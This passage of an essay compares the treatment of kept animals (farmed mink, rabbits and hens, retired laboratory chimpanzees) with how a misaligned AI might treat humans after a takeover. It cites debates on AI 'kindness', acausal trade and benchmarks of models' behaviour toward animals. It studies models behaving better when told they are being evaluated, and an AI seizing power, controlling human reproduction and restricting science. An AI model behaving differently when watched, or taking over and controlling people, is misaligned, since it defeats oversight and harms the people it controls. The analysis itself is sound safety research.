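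Farms generally did not install pools. More than twenty years later, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, an opinion from the EU's food safety agency (EFSA), still lists open water among the features farmers could add to mink cages. According to FVE, the federation of European veterinarians, the agency concluded that current housing on fur farms neither prevents nor substantially reduces the main welfare problems.

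Farmers are more likely to adopt cheaper improvements. Meagher, Ahloy Dallaire and colleagues (2014), in *Benefits of a Ball and Chain*, began their main experiment with 2,032 mink and found that simple objects in the cage improved welfare and breeding success. A farmer can sell the extra young, whereas a pool takes up room, needs cleaning and probably adds nothing to the price of a pelt. Germany eventually required swimming water and much larger enclosures for mink, and its last fur farm closed in 2019.

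So good evidence of what mink want did little to help those kept for fur. The effect of such evidence is easier to see in a sanctuary, where the keepers have little use for the animals.

### Chimpanzees in retirement

American laboratories used chimpanzees for decades to study hepatitis, HIV and the effects of space flight. In 2000 Congress set up a national system of sanctuaries for chimpanzees that researchers no longer needed, and in 2015 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided to retire all those it still held for research. The largest sanctuary, Chimp Haven in Louisiana, has about 300. The law allows only non-invasive research on them, such as watching how they behave. The sanctuary doesn't sell them or need them to carry on their species.

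A chimpanzee that once lived in a laboratory cage may now have grass, trees to climb, and a group of companions. Staff use food rewards to train it to offer an arm for an injection, so it can refuse by walking away. Vets can still sedate it when they think it needs treatment. Federal law forbids killing a retired chimpanzee except in its own interest, and many live into their forties or fifties.

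Chimpanzees in sanctuaries still can't leave. Walls, fences or moats surround their enclosures, partly because chimpanzees can maim people and partly because one raised in a laboratory would probably die in the Louisiana woods. Staff also decide which chimpanzees live together, although they introduce them slowly and separate those that fight. The chimpanzees aren't allowed to breed either. Males at Chimp Haven have vasectomies, so unlike most neutered dogs, they keep their hormones and can still mate. One vasectomy failed, and a baby was born there in 2007.

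Money is part of the reason for this rule, since a new chimpanzee might need fifty years of care. But a richer sanctuary would probably have the same rule, because its staff would think that no more chimpanzees should be born in captivity, and the babies could not be released into the wild. A female who wants an infant is prevented from having one because of her keepers' beliefs about chimpanzees that don't yet exist. Those beliefs may be right, but they aren't based on her wishes.

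Even the move to a sanctuary may depend on people's judgement. In 2019 the NIH decided that 44 chimpanzees in New Mexico were too frail to travel. Animal welfare groups sued, and in 2022 a federal judge ruled that keeping them there broke the law. Both sides claimed to be acting for the chimpanzees, who could not themselves choose between staying in a familiar building and making a risky journey to a better place.

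### Citizens and sovereigns

In *Zoopolis*, Donaldson and Kymlicka try to describe what people would owe animals if they took such wishes seriously everywhere. They propose basing each animal's political status on how it lives with humans.

Donaldson and Kymlicka would give domestic animals, as fellow citizens, a right to live in the society that bred them, to receive medical care and to have their interests count when the community makes its rules. The animals would also have duties, such as learning not to bite. People could use some wool or eggs if taking them did the animal no harm, but could not kill it for meat. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept some limits on breeding, since a community has to be able to look after its new members.

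Wild animals would have sovereignty over the places where they live. People could not settle or clear that land as though it were empty, and would have to accept some expense or inconvenience to avoid harming the animals there, for instance by rerouting roads. They could help in a disaster, as long as this didn't make the animals dependent on them. Animals such as pigeons and rats, which live among people without belonging to them, would be something like resident foreigners. They could not be expelled, but they would have fewer claims to care.

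The philosopher Oscar Horta objects to sovereignty for wild animals because most of them die soon after birth. In his view, leaving them alone is more like ignoring a humanitarian disaster than respecting a foreign country. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that wild animals are competent to live their own lives, and that large-scale rescue would mean taking over those lives. No country has adopted their scheme, so it is evidence of what some people think respect would require, not of what keepers do. But the part about sovereignty shows that a powerful party that respects weaker ones might choose not to keep them at all.

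### A trillionth of the universe

In 2023, Christiano and Soares argued in the comments on an essay by Soares about whether an AI might have a faint version of this motive. Christiano used "kindness" to mean a willingness to spend a tiny share of one's resources on helping existing weak agents get what they want. Soares thought that word had too many other associations and used "pseudokindness" instead.

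Christiano thinks humans collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weak agents. World output is about 110 trillion dollars a year, so a millionth of that is about 110 million dollars. The ASPCA, a single American animal charity, spends more than that, although some of the money pays for neutering, which may not be what the animals would prefer.

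Christiano then asked why anyone should be confident that an AI would have a million times less kindness than humans, or about a trillionth. Humans are the only very capable minds anyone has observed, and they have some kindness, even toward fish, which evolution didn't select for. A preference this small is hardly a handicap, so there is little selection pressure against it, and a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind. AI systems also learn by imitating people, and developers reward them for at least seeming kind.

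A trillionth of the reachable universe could be plenty. If a billionth is at least a galaxy, as Greenblatt's critic estimated, then a trillionth is about a hundred million stars.

Christiano still thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He also accepted one argument against his view. Evolution stopped shaping humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness were a serious liability in enough of that training, it would eventually disappear.

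Soares conceded that an AI which spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way might give them an enjoyable future, but he doubted that an AI would do it in exactly the right way. It might grant people every wish within a budget, and only the most careful would survive. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences meant letting the baby grow up. He and Yudkowsky add, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms because there are so many of them.

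He also denied that humans are pseudokind. He said he might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same money could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would likewise teach it friendship before granting its wishes. On this view, a helper with a small budget for others doesn't spend it on what they want, because it can always find a similar option that it thinks is better for them.

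Christiano answered that ordinary helpers don't behave like this. Most people try another plan if the creatures they are trying to help hate the first one. He thought that only some utilitarians (people who aim to produce the greatest total good) might continue with help that its recipients considered as bad as murder. Respecting someone's preferences usually includes some respect for their independence, and a helper can respect both without a complete theory of what they would want if they were wiser.

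Soares replied that the creatures might not object, because they might agree to each small step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. But he became slightly more inclined to think that an AI might keep existing people and warp them in a direction it preferred. He put the chance of this at one in a thousand or more.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different objection. He could imagine an AI of roughly human ability that cared about existing beings and what they want, but he didn't expect that concern to survive once the AI had thought much harder. "Existing", "weak" and "preference" might all turn out to be confused ideas. He suspected that after enough reflection he himself would see no reason to favour the creatures alive in 2022 over others that could exist in their place. An AI might also come to care about some idealised human that real people would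 not recognise. Christiano thought that most humans would never reason their way out of caring about those who already exist, and that Habryka's claim about human nature was surprising.

The treatment of animals supports Christiano's premise, since people do spend money on creatures that can do nothing for them, and some even test what mink prefer. But the average person spends more on using animals than on helping them. Livestock farming in the EU alone turns over 400 billion euros a year, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security*. A small preference for helping chickens does little for them if the same people have a stronger preference for eating them. Christiano had set such cases aside, since he was asking only about an AI with no strong reason to harm people.

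Soares can cite reproduction as a case where keepers override animals' wishes. Sanctuary staff consult chimpanzees about food, injections and companions but overrule them about having offspring, and dog owners do much the same. These keepers sincerely believe they know better, and they are neither callous nor ill-informed. Soares has less support for the claim that helpers remake creatures in their own image, since nobody at Chimp Haven is trying to breed gentler chimpanzees.

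We can compare Habryka's prediction with the conclusions of people who have thought about animals for a long time. Francione decided that there should be no more pets. Some philosophers who worry about suffering in the wild would redesign nature if they could. Reflection has evidently led both far from what most animal lovers want. Yet Francione looks after his rescued dogs and doesn't propose replacing them with better ones. At least among people, long reflection has led to conclusions that are much worse for animals that might be born than for those already alive.

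Christiano's case concerned a weaker species that could explain clearly what it wanted. None of the animals in these laboratories and sanctuaries could do that, so the way they were treated can't show how people would treat such a species.

### Keeping an animal for someone else's money

A boarding kennel looks after dogs it doesn't own, and its manager needn't like them. The dogs get walks because their owners pay for walks and might notice if they didn't happen. Suppose that a walk costs the kennel an amount C, that the kennel would lose an amount L if an owner caught it cheating, and that the chance of this is q. A manager who cares only about money will walk the dog if

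q × L > C

A manager who becomes rich has no new reason to walk the dogs. The manager's motive depends on whether the owners asked for walks, how much they would mind if the dogs went without, and whether they can check.

Egg farmers are in a similar position when supermarkets want cage-free eggs. In the 2010s, many food companies promised campaigners that they would stop buying eggs from caged hens by the end of 2025. Food Ingredients First reports that the campaign group Compassion in World Farming put the average company's progress at 79%, up from 64% in an earlier count. That is a large change for a promise that no law enforced, but about a fifth of the eggs still came from caged hens when many of the deadlines passed. True average progress may be lower, because companies that published nothing about their progress would be hard to include.

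Farmers have mostly met the pledge's terms on cages, but it doesn't mention bone health, male chicks or the age of slaughter. Nearly all the hens in Danish barns had broken keel bones. A buyer can quickly see whether a shed contains cages, but would need an X-ray machine to check for these fractures.

### Voters and other people's pigs

California went further and made the standard law. In 2018 more than 60% of its voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of certain pork, veal and eggs from animals kept in close confinement, even if the farm is in another state. *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*, a campaign page, quotes the law's definition, under which an animal must be able to lie down, stand up, fully extend its limbs and turn around freely. The law also sets space requirements, such as 24 square feet (about 2.2 square metres) for a breeding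 pig, and inspectors certify farms that supply the state.

Farmers use the exceptions in Proposition 12 as fully as they follow its rules. The law lets them confine a sow in a crate for the five days before she is due to give birth and while she is nursing. It doesn't cover meat chickens, and farmers who sell only outside California can ignore it.

Pork producers have also tried to stop voters from imposing housing standards on farms in other states. They lost in the US Supreme Court in 2023, by five votes to four. Straight Arrow News' *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power* describes their next attempt, the Save Our Bacon Act, which would bar states from imposing such standards. Supporters cite a study that found price rises of nearly 20% in California for the products covered. Opponents point to official figures showing that about 27% of producers already comply, without much disruption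 to the market. The House of Representatives passed the measure in April 2026 as part of a larger farm bill, by 224 votes to 200.

The Senate's agriculture committee left the act out of its version of the Farm Bill, though senators could still add it later, according to Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026). The main American veterinary association backed the pork producers, arguing that Proposition 12 lacks a scientific basis and limits vets' freedom to do what suits each animal. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, accused the association of supporting cages too small to turn around in. Sows have no say in the decision, though each side can name something a sow would want.

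### A promise to hens

In Europe, about 1.4 million people signed End the Cage Age, a petition asking the EU to ban cages for farm animals. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, promised in June 2021 to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed the date and refused to set another. On 25 November 2026, the General Court of the European Union ruled that this was unlawful and that, as long as the Commission says it intends to act, it must tell citizens when (*European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’*, 2026).

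The ruling doesn't directly change anything for hens. According to UA.News' *EU court finds European Commission inactive on cage ban*, the judges set no deadline, and the Commission could escape its duty by formally dropping the promise. The Commission has told campaigners that it won't do so. It has plans for hens and pigs but no clear timetable for calves, rabbits or ducks.

FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* describes a leaked draft of the law on poultry, which the Commission was expected to present on 9 December 2026. Farmers with cages would have 12 years to replace them, possibly until 2040. Hatcheries would have five years to stop routinely killing male chicks, or ten if they export chicks outside the EU. The draft could still change, and would then have to pass through the EU's lawmaking process. In 2025 about 135 million hens, just over a third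 of the EU's flock, were in enriched cages.

The Commission estimates in the same draft that both reforms together would add about 0.3 cents to the cost of producing an egg and 0.53% to its price in the shops. If the ban arrives in 2040, it will have taken 19 years from the first promise, or about a dozen generations of laying hens. Such a small price increase for people buying eggs can't explain most of the delay. But farmers would have to pay for new sheds long before they earned the money back, and they lobbied hard, while cages were a minor concern for most voters. Greenblatt worries that an AI might care slightly about humans but never get round to acting on it, and the delay in banning cages is a human example of this.

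### Selling human welfare to aliens

If a misaligned AI had taken over, voters on Earth could not make demands of it. Any reward for sparing humans would have to come from aliens or partners in an acausal trade. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, suggests that those partners could include humans who kept control of their AIs in other branches of the universe, if such branches exist. An AI might also suspect that it was in a simulation run by someone who rewards AIs for sparing their makers.

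Greenblatt argues that only a few of these parties would need to care, because keeping humans alive would take so little of the AI's resources. He acknowledges that they might have better uses for their own resources, and that an AI might not accept this sort of reasoning. One reader saw only a 5–10% chance that trade with aliens would give an AI a reason to spare people. The reader thought the aliens would have to be sad about losing humans in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. Habryka considered trade a better reason for hope than kindness, but noticed a circularity in it, since humans can offer an AI something only if, in some other version of events, they would have kept control and had something to give.

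Cage laws suggest that it would matter what these payers specified and how they checked. An alien who wanted humans to exist might be satisfied with frozen embryos. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. The buyers could see whether the people were alive and healthy, but would have trouble finding out how they had lived, especially if the AI could edit their memories.

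In an acausal trade, no one inspects how the AI treats humans, so the other party has to predict what the AI will do, and the AI has to guess what that party wants. Both would find it easier to agree on something simple, such as "don't kill them", than on the details of a good life. A simulator could watch everything, and an AI that took seriously the possibility of being in a simulation would behave as though it were being watched. But it would still have to guess the simulator's standard. If it guessed that the simulator cared only about survival, it might do little more than keep the humans alive.

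Payment can also lead to worse treatment. Greenblatt raises the possibility that someone might pay an AI to hurt humans, as a threat against a third party who cares about them. He thinks this is unlikely, because it's unclear why anyone would bother with such a powerless group, but it could be worse than death for the people involved. If aliens cared more about humans, they would pay more to have humans treated well, but they would also be easier to threaten in this way.

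### The ten conditions under both motives

The grades for respect describe a keeper who wants existing beings to get what they want, and the grades for payment describe one who cares only about being paid.

| Condition | Respect for its wishes | Payment by others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food and shelter | Needed, unless it prefers to find its own | Needed if the payer wants it alive and awake |
| Health care and pain relief | Needed: nearly every animal tries to escape pain | Tolerated: the keeper treats what the payer would notice |
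| Freedom from fear | Needed | Tolerated: fear is hard to measure and easy to leave out of a contract |
| Normal behaviour | Needed: strong urges are what tests such as the mink's detect | Tolerated: a law can require a perch or room to turn around |
| Chosen company | Needed, though sanctuary staff form the groups | Tolerated: few standards mention it |
| Movement | Needed, but sanctuaries deny it for safety | Tolerated within the enclosure; leaving is sacrificed if the keeper must have the animal to be paid |
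| Reproduction | Needed, but sanctuaries deny it to avoid more births in captivity | Tolerated: it depends on whether the payer wants more of them |
| An unaltered body and lineage | Body needed, lineage tolerated: the unborn have no wishes yet | Tolerated: the payer would have to forbid each change |
| A full lifespan | Needed if it wants to go on living | Tolerated: needed only if payment depends on it |
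| Power to contest the keeper's decisions | Needed as a source of information, but the keeper may still overrule it | Tolerated: the payer can contest, and the animal can't |

Even sanctuaries with wealth and goodwill don't let their chimpanzees move freely or breed, because chimpanzees in America have no safe place to go and no wild home for their young. Neither reason would apply to people who could feed themselves and bring up their own children. A keeper that respected their wishes might still stop them from having children if it decided, as Francione did about dogs, that it would be kinder if there were no more of them.

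## Does the comparison hold for humans kept by an AI?

The step from kept animals to kept humans rests on three premises:

1. How a keeper treats a being follows from the keeper's motive.
2. A misaligned AI might spare humans from the same kind of motive.
3. No other difference between the two cases breaks the link between motive and treatment.

If all three are true, humans kept for a particular reason would lose whatever animals kept for that reason lose.

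Comparing laboratories, farms, homes and zoos gives only weak support for the first premise, because people mostly keep different species in each. Dogs may live better than chickens because owners want their company, but it may also matter that dogs are unusually good at getting human attention. A fairer test would compare animals of the same species under different keepers.

### One species, several keepers

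The European rabbit makes this test possible. Scientists, farmers and families all keep it. It also lives wild in Spain and Portugal, where it is native, and in Australia, where British settlers introduced it.

The EU (2010) requires laboratories to provide at least 3,500 square centimetres of floor for one rabbit weighing under three kilograms, or for two that get along. The enclosure must normally have a raised shelf that a rabbit can lie on or move underneath.

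Farmed rabbits have much less space than laboratory rabbits. In 2017, 85% of EU production used barren wire cages, according to *Welfare of growing rabbits* (2024), a review by Compassion in Food Business, a campaign group's programme for food companies. Each growing rabbit had 450 to 600 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper, and weighed 2.3 kilograms on average at slaughter. Two laboratory rabbits of that weight sharing the legal minimum floor area would each have three to four times as much space.

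*Enhancing Rabbit Welfare in Intensive Production Systems* (Lastovska, Dyman and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure of about 3,000 square centimetres, but for a rabbit caged alone. Even that rabbit can't make more than one or two jumps in a row or stand upright on its hind legs.

The nearest legal standard for pets' living space applies to breeders. Guidance under *The Animal Welfare (Licensing of Activities Involving Animals) (Scotland) Regulations 2021* sets a minimum of 0.75 square metres for a rabbit of up to four kilograms, not counting its exercise area. British welfare charities advise owners to give a pair of rabbits about six square metres.

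The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) lists the wild rabbit as endangered in its native range, where two viral diseases, myxomatosis and rabbit haemorrhagic disease, have killed much of the population. Conservationists in Spain and Portugal build burrows and release more rabbits, largely because the Iberian lynx eats little else. In Australia, the authorities have deliberately spread the same two viruses because rabbits strip pasture and native plants.

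| Where the rabbit lives | Floor space | Company | Breeding | Usual age at death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU laboratory | 3,500 cm² for one or two rabbits under 3 kg | Alone, or with companions staff choose | Breeders plan it | Whenever the study ends |
| EU meat farm, barren cage | 450–600 cm² per growing rabbit | A few other young rabbits; breeding females usually live alone with their litters | Staff inseminate females on a schedule | About 10 to 12 weeks |
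| British home | Charities advise 6 m² for a pair; many hutches are far smaller | One companion, or none | Owners usually prevent it | About 4 years, though 8 to 12 is possible |
| Wild, Spain and Portugal | A hectare or more | Its own group | Free | Mostly in the first year |
| Wild, Australia | A hectare or more | Its own group | Free | Mostly in the first year, often from a virus people released |

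Lastovska and colleagues report that haemorrhagic disease can kill nearly every rabbit in an outbreak, and they recommend that farmers vaccinate against both diseases. A farmer, a pet owner and an Australian pest controller may all know the same facts about rabbit biology, but the farmer and the pet owner use them to protect rabbits from the virus, while the pest controller uses them to infect rabbits.

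### How much law and price explain

The keeper's motive explains some columns of the table better than others. It explains the age at death well, since most scientists and farmers gain nothing by letting a rabbit grow old, while a pet owner usually wants it to live as long as possible. It also explains who controls breeding.

It explains floor space much less well. The EU has no specific law on farmed rabbits, although they are its second most numerous farmed species, according to *Health and welfare of rabbits farmed in different production systems* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020), an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority. Farmers need only meet the general rules for all farm animals. Much of the gap in space would disappear if lawmakers gave farmed rabbits the same standards as laboratory rabbits.

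A law can change how farmers keep animals without changing their reason for keeping them. Austria banned cages for meat rabbits in 2012, and Compassion in Food Business (2024) lists the rules for the housing that replaced them. Growing rabbits must have at least 800 square centimetres each and breeding adults at least 6,000. Farmers must also provide hay or straw and something to gnaw, and can't use wire mesh floors. But they may still choose which rabbits breed, and they still slaughter the young for meat.

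The laws partly reflect motive, however. The EU's laboratory directive lets agricultural research that needs to imitate a commercial farm follow the general farm rules instead. Two rabbits of the same weight in the same building could therefore have different legal minimums because the scientists want to learn different things from them.

Nielsen and colleagues also estimated how much farmers could improve rabbits' lives while still producing meat. They listed 20 problems, such as hunger, fear and restricted movement. Experts judged how many rabbits had each problem in each kind of housing, for how much of their lives, and how badly it affected them. The team combined these judgements into a score, with higher scores meaning worse welfare. Growing rabbits scored 3.5 in conventional cages and 1.0 in elevated pens, which hold larger groups. The plausible ranges were wide, from 2.1 to 5.9 for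 the cages and from 0.5 to 2.0 for the pens, because few researchers have measured these problems directly.

More freedom did not always give a better score. Newborn rabbits did worst outdoors, where heat and cold can harm them. But a farmer who can afford elevated pens could probably prevent much of the suffering that rabbits experience in conventional cages and still sell their meat.

Custom also affects how people treat a species. Spain, France and Italy produce 83% of Europe's farmed rabbit meat, while people in many other European countries know rabbits mainly as pets, according to *A pilot study about on-farm assessment of health and welfare in rabbits*. But affection doesn't guarantee good conditions. Surveys by the British veterinary charity PDSA suggest that about half of pet rabbits live alone, although rabbits are sociable and a second one would cost most owners little.

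The first premise is therefore too strong. A keeper's motive is a good guide to what the keeper can't give up, such as the farmer's choice of slaughter age, but law, price, habit and knowledge decide most of the rest of an animal's treatment. This weaker premise is enough for an argument about reliable sacrifices, because those are the losses that remain when the keeper has plenty of money and goodwill.

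### Would an AI have motives like ours?

An AI's drives may not resemble any human's. In their online answers to readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating alignment as a single scale, on which an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time must be 95% nice. A mind could share nearly all our values and still create a future we would hate. Their example, from a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky, is a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty, which might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect anyone to build such an AI, since engineers who could load every other value correctly could probably load that one too.

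This objection is strong against predictions about what an AI would feel but weaker against predictions about how it would treat us, because the way people treat animals depends mostly on what they want from them. A pet owner wants a particular individual, a conservationist wants a kind of creature to go on existing, a farmer wants something the animal makes, and a scientist wants information. An AI with a very strange drive would probably still want one of these things from us. For example, an AI that wanted people to hum at a certain pitch, for reasons no human could understand, would have much the same interest in breeding them selectively as a farmer has in breeding cattle.

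The reply works only if the AI wants living humans in particular. A drive that was first directed at humans might end up satisfied by something else, such as the approving creatures in *AI 2027*, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves. The AI might then keep those creatures instead of people.

There is also some reason to expect an AI to pick up human attitudes. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they could absorb people's habit of caring more about pets than about farm animals. Researchers have begun to test whether they have.

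### Pets, pigs and opossums

The best-known early test is AnimalHarmBench (2025), in which models answer thousands of questions about many kinds of animals and other models judge whether each answer makes harm to animals more or less likely. Scores vary by model and by kind of animal, but the test measures the advice models give, not which animal they would choose to save.

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested language models' attitudes to animals in several ways. For one test, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write statements in which a person casually approved of using animals, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. They checked the statements by hand and showed 1,003 of them to 17 models. On average, the models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating on the basis of species) but judged only 34% to be morally wrong. They condemned the use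 of animals for fur most often, at 49%, and for meat least often, at 28%.

They condemned statements about rabbits 69% of the time, more often than for any other animal. The rate for sheep was 27%. This may be because many people who write in English know rabbits as pets. But the statements about rabbits may also have mentioned fur or laboratory tests more often, so the gap can't be attributed to the animal alone.

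In another test, Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins, but wrote something neutral or approving 59% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens. The models seem to have learned what talk about animals shocks people, but that doesn't necessarily mean they value a dog above a pig. In a separate set of dilemmas, seven models nearly always chose to save one human, even over 100 dogs or 100 pigs.

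### When kindness costs fuel

A model's actions toward animals may be better evidence than its statements about them. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine models in charge of tractors in a simulated maize harvest. When an animal blocked the route, a model could drive over it without penalty, swerve around it, which usually used two units of fuel, or take a longer detour. Each tractor started with enough fuel to harvest the whole crop without hitting anything. Hitting a rock used ten units and dented the tractor. All nine models avoided nearly all the rocks, so they were able to apply the game's rules.

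Brazilek and colleagues first told the models that they would be scored on crops, teamwork and morality, without mentioning animals. Under these instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over the animal in 0.4% of encounters and GPT-4o mini in 98.8%. The researchers then removed morality from the list. They could compare six models that reason in writing before answering, and in these the rate rose to between 85% and 100%. Terra, which had the lowest rate under the first instructions, rose to 100%.

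All nine models also killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models spared farm animals partly because they belong to someone. The preference for farm animals looks like the reverse of the refusals that Jotautaitė and colleagues found, but the game included wild animals such as opossums and no pets. It therefore doesn't directly show whether a model would swerve further for a dog than for a pig.

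The models may also have cared less because nothing real was at stake. DeepSeek V3.1 once reasoned that running over an animal was acceptable because this was a game. But it still spared nearly all the animals when morality counted, so treating the harvest as a game can't fully explain the difference.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on instructions. Ten models acted as travel agents and booked outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the worst two 19%. The researchers had made the exploitative outing the closest match to the customer's request, so these results aren't clear evidence of indifference. When the researchers told the models they worked for a company that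 valued people, animals and places, the avoidance rate rose by between 17 and 77 percentage points.

Across the 13 scenarios, the models also tended to avoid the exploitative option more often when the welfare problems had attracted more public controversy. They avoided it 83% of the time when the customer wanted a dolphin swim in Hawaii, but only 1% of the time when the customer wanted a marine park in Orlando.

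In both experiments, the animals mostly did well when someone had asked for kindness. The models behaved more like a kennel manager who walks the dogs because customers ask for it than like an owner who loves animals. If an AI's care for humans worked the same way, that care would be at risk after a takeover, when the AI no longer had to follow anyone's requests.

### Why a model's stated views are weak evidence

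A model's account of its own values may not match how it makes decisions. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages, each described by four qualities such as safety. They used the choices to estimate how much weight a model gave each quality. These estimates predicted the model's choice in new cases about 80% of the time. But the quality the model named as most important was the one with the highest estimated weight only 61% of the time.

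How consistent a model's values look also depends on which answers researchers allow. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with how they chose in detailed dilemmas. They measured the match with a correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose one value from every abstract pair. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "depends". When models could give these answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

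A deeper problem with using any such test to predict a takeover is that a misaligned AI could have learned to give the answers people like, which developers reward, without learning the goals its developers intended. In the harvest game, Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 19% of the animals under the usual instructions, 10% when Brazilek and colleagues told it that it was being evaluated, and 0.6% when they told it that its treatment of animals would count. An AI that could guess what its testers wanted might not need to be told, and might behave well only until the test ended.

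The models in these studies were also deciding how to treat animals, or choosing between animals and people, not deciding what to do with humans under their control. The closest evidence comes from Jotautaitė and colleagues, who gave seven models dilemmas in which a human and a chimpanzee were both dying and there was medicine for only one. All seven were neutral when the two had equal mental abilities, but five favoured the chimpanzee when its abilities were greater. A superintelligence that ranked lives this way might put its own kind far above humans. However, the wording of the dilemmas drew attention to mental ability, which may have produced the preference for the chimpanzee.

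So the second premise is possible but unproven. The studies suggest that models trained on human writing learn some human attitudes to animals, but they provide little evidence about which of those attitudes, if any, a misaligned AI would act on once it had power.

### Can humans talk their way out?

The most obvious difference between humans and kept animals is that humans can say what they want. Mason and colleagues had to fit weighted doors to cages to find out how much mink wanted to swim, whereas an AI could ask a person. Speech would be most useful if the AI already cared about the answer, because it would prevent honest mistakes about what people want.

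Speech might achieve much less with a keeper that wanted something else. Slavery in the American South offers some evidence. Enslaved people could talk, bargain and refuse, and some negotiated garden plots or small payments. Their owners still decided where they lived and sold children away from their parents. The law did not recognise enslaved people's marriages, and several states made it a crime to teach them to read. Owners wanted labour, and they still controlled much the same things that farmers control in animals kept for their produce.

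Speech helped to end slavery, mainly by reaching outsiders. Frederick Douglass escaped in 1838 and published an account of his life in 1845. His readers in the North and in Britain could vote, raise money and put pressure on governments. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by force. Humans kept by a superintelligence might have no outsiders to appeal to and no realistic chance of a successful revolt.

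The second hopeful difference is that looking after humans would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, by Greenblatt's estimate. This is a good reason to expect that kept humans would get better food, housing and medicine than most farm animals do.

But if caring for humans takes few of an AI's resources, that removes only a reason for neglect. In the harvest game, swerving used no extra fuel about a fifth of the time, and some models drove over animals even then. GPT-5.6 Terra brought in more of its own crop than any other model while sparing nearly every animal, so sparing them hardly interfered with the harvest. The other models could have been kinder with little loss to their harvests, but without an instruction to be moral they mostly weren't. Having ample resources also doesn't prevent losses that the keeper wants, just as getting rich doesn't make a pet owner willing to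 let the dog choose another family.

### Better engineering and no inspectors

Other differences make the human case look worse. Breeders can only use the variation they find in living animals. They wait a generation for each result and often get unwanted side effects, such as lame chickens and Pugs that struggle to breathe. An AI might change human genes or brains directly, so it could make larger changes faster.

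Better engineering could also reduce suffering. A breeder who fully understood chickens might produce one that grew fast and still walked well. An AI could likewise make captive humans healthy and remove their wish to leave. They might have better welfare than any animal on a modern farm, yet have bodies and minds that suited the keeper's purposes more closely. On Cochrane's account of liberty, humans altered before birth so that they could never form a plan of life might not have an interest in being free.

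An AI that could redesign people could also replace them, as the example of the AI that loved symmetry suggests. Replacement is therefore a greater danger to humans kept as workers or research subjects than being kept in a small cage.

Humans are also more dangerous to keep than rabbits, because they could build a rival AI. Even an AI that was fond of people might therefore limit their science, their computers and perhaps their private conversations. Kept animals face no close equivalent of this loss. The AI would have the most reason to impose such limits while its hold on power was insecure, and might have less once no human invention could threaten it.

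The people alive at the time of a takeover would remember freedom. Most farm and laboratory animals descend from many generations of captives, and breeders have often favoured those that coped well with captivity. The first captive humans would be more like polar bears caught in the wild than like domestic rabbits, and might suffer more from the same conditions. Their grandchildren might suffer less, either because they had known nothing else or because the AI had selectively bred people who coped well.

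The last difference is that there might be nobody besides the AI who cares how the humans are kept. Animals have inspectors and cage laws because people other than their keepers demand them, and rabbits give a rough idea of how much this pressure matters. The EU made detailed rules for laboratories, where a rabbit has a shelf and room for a few hops, but it made none specific to rabbits on meat farms, where most growing rabbits had less floor space than a sheet of paper.

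This comparison probably overstates the danger for humans, since the farmer was also trying to save money and a rich AI would have less reason to. Several AIs might also share power, and one might restrain how another treated people, but only if it cared how humans lived or had something to gain by objecting. If AIs that were indifferent to one another's captives took over completely, humans would have less protection than a farmed rabbit, because the farmer's neighbours can vote for laws that protect the rabbit.

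### Which losses carry over

A weaker form of the argument holds. If an AI kept humans for a motive like one of ours, the humans would probably lose whatever that motive requires a keeper to deny them. We can't infer that they would also suffer everything else that happens to animals we keep for that motive.

The comparison holds best for control over reproduction and lineage. Scientists, farmers and pet owners all want to decide what the next generation will be like, and having more money doesn't change that. An AI would be better at controlling reproduction than any breeder, and there might be nobody to forbid it. The main exceptions are an AI that wants wild, unaltered humans and one that respects what people want for their families.

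The lack of power to contest the keeper's decisions also carries over, and becomes worse, because kept animals at least have human defenders.

Humans kept by an AI mostly wouldn't face the crowding, hunger, untreated pain and boredom that many kept animals do. These problems usually come from a shortage of money or knowledge, and a powerful AI should have plenty of both. They could still occur if the AI wanted as much as possible of whatever humans produced, or if it cared too little to do more than keep them alive.

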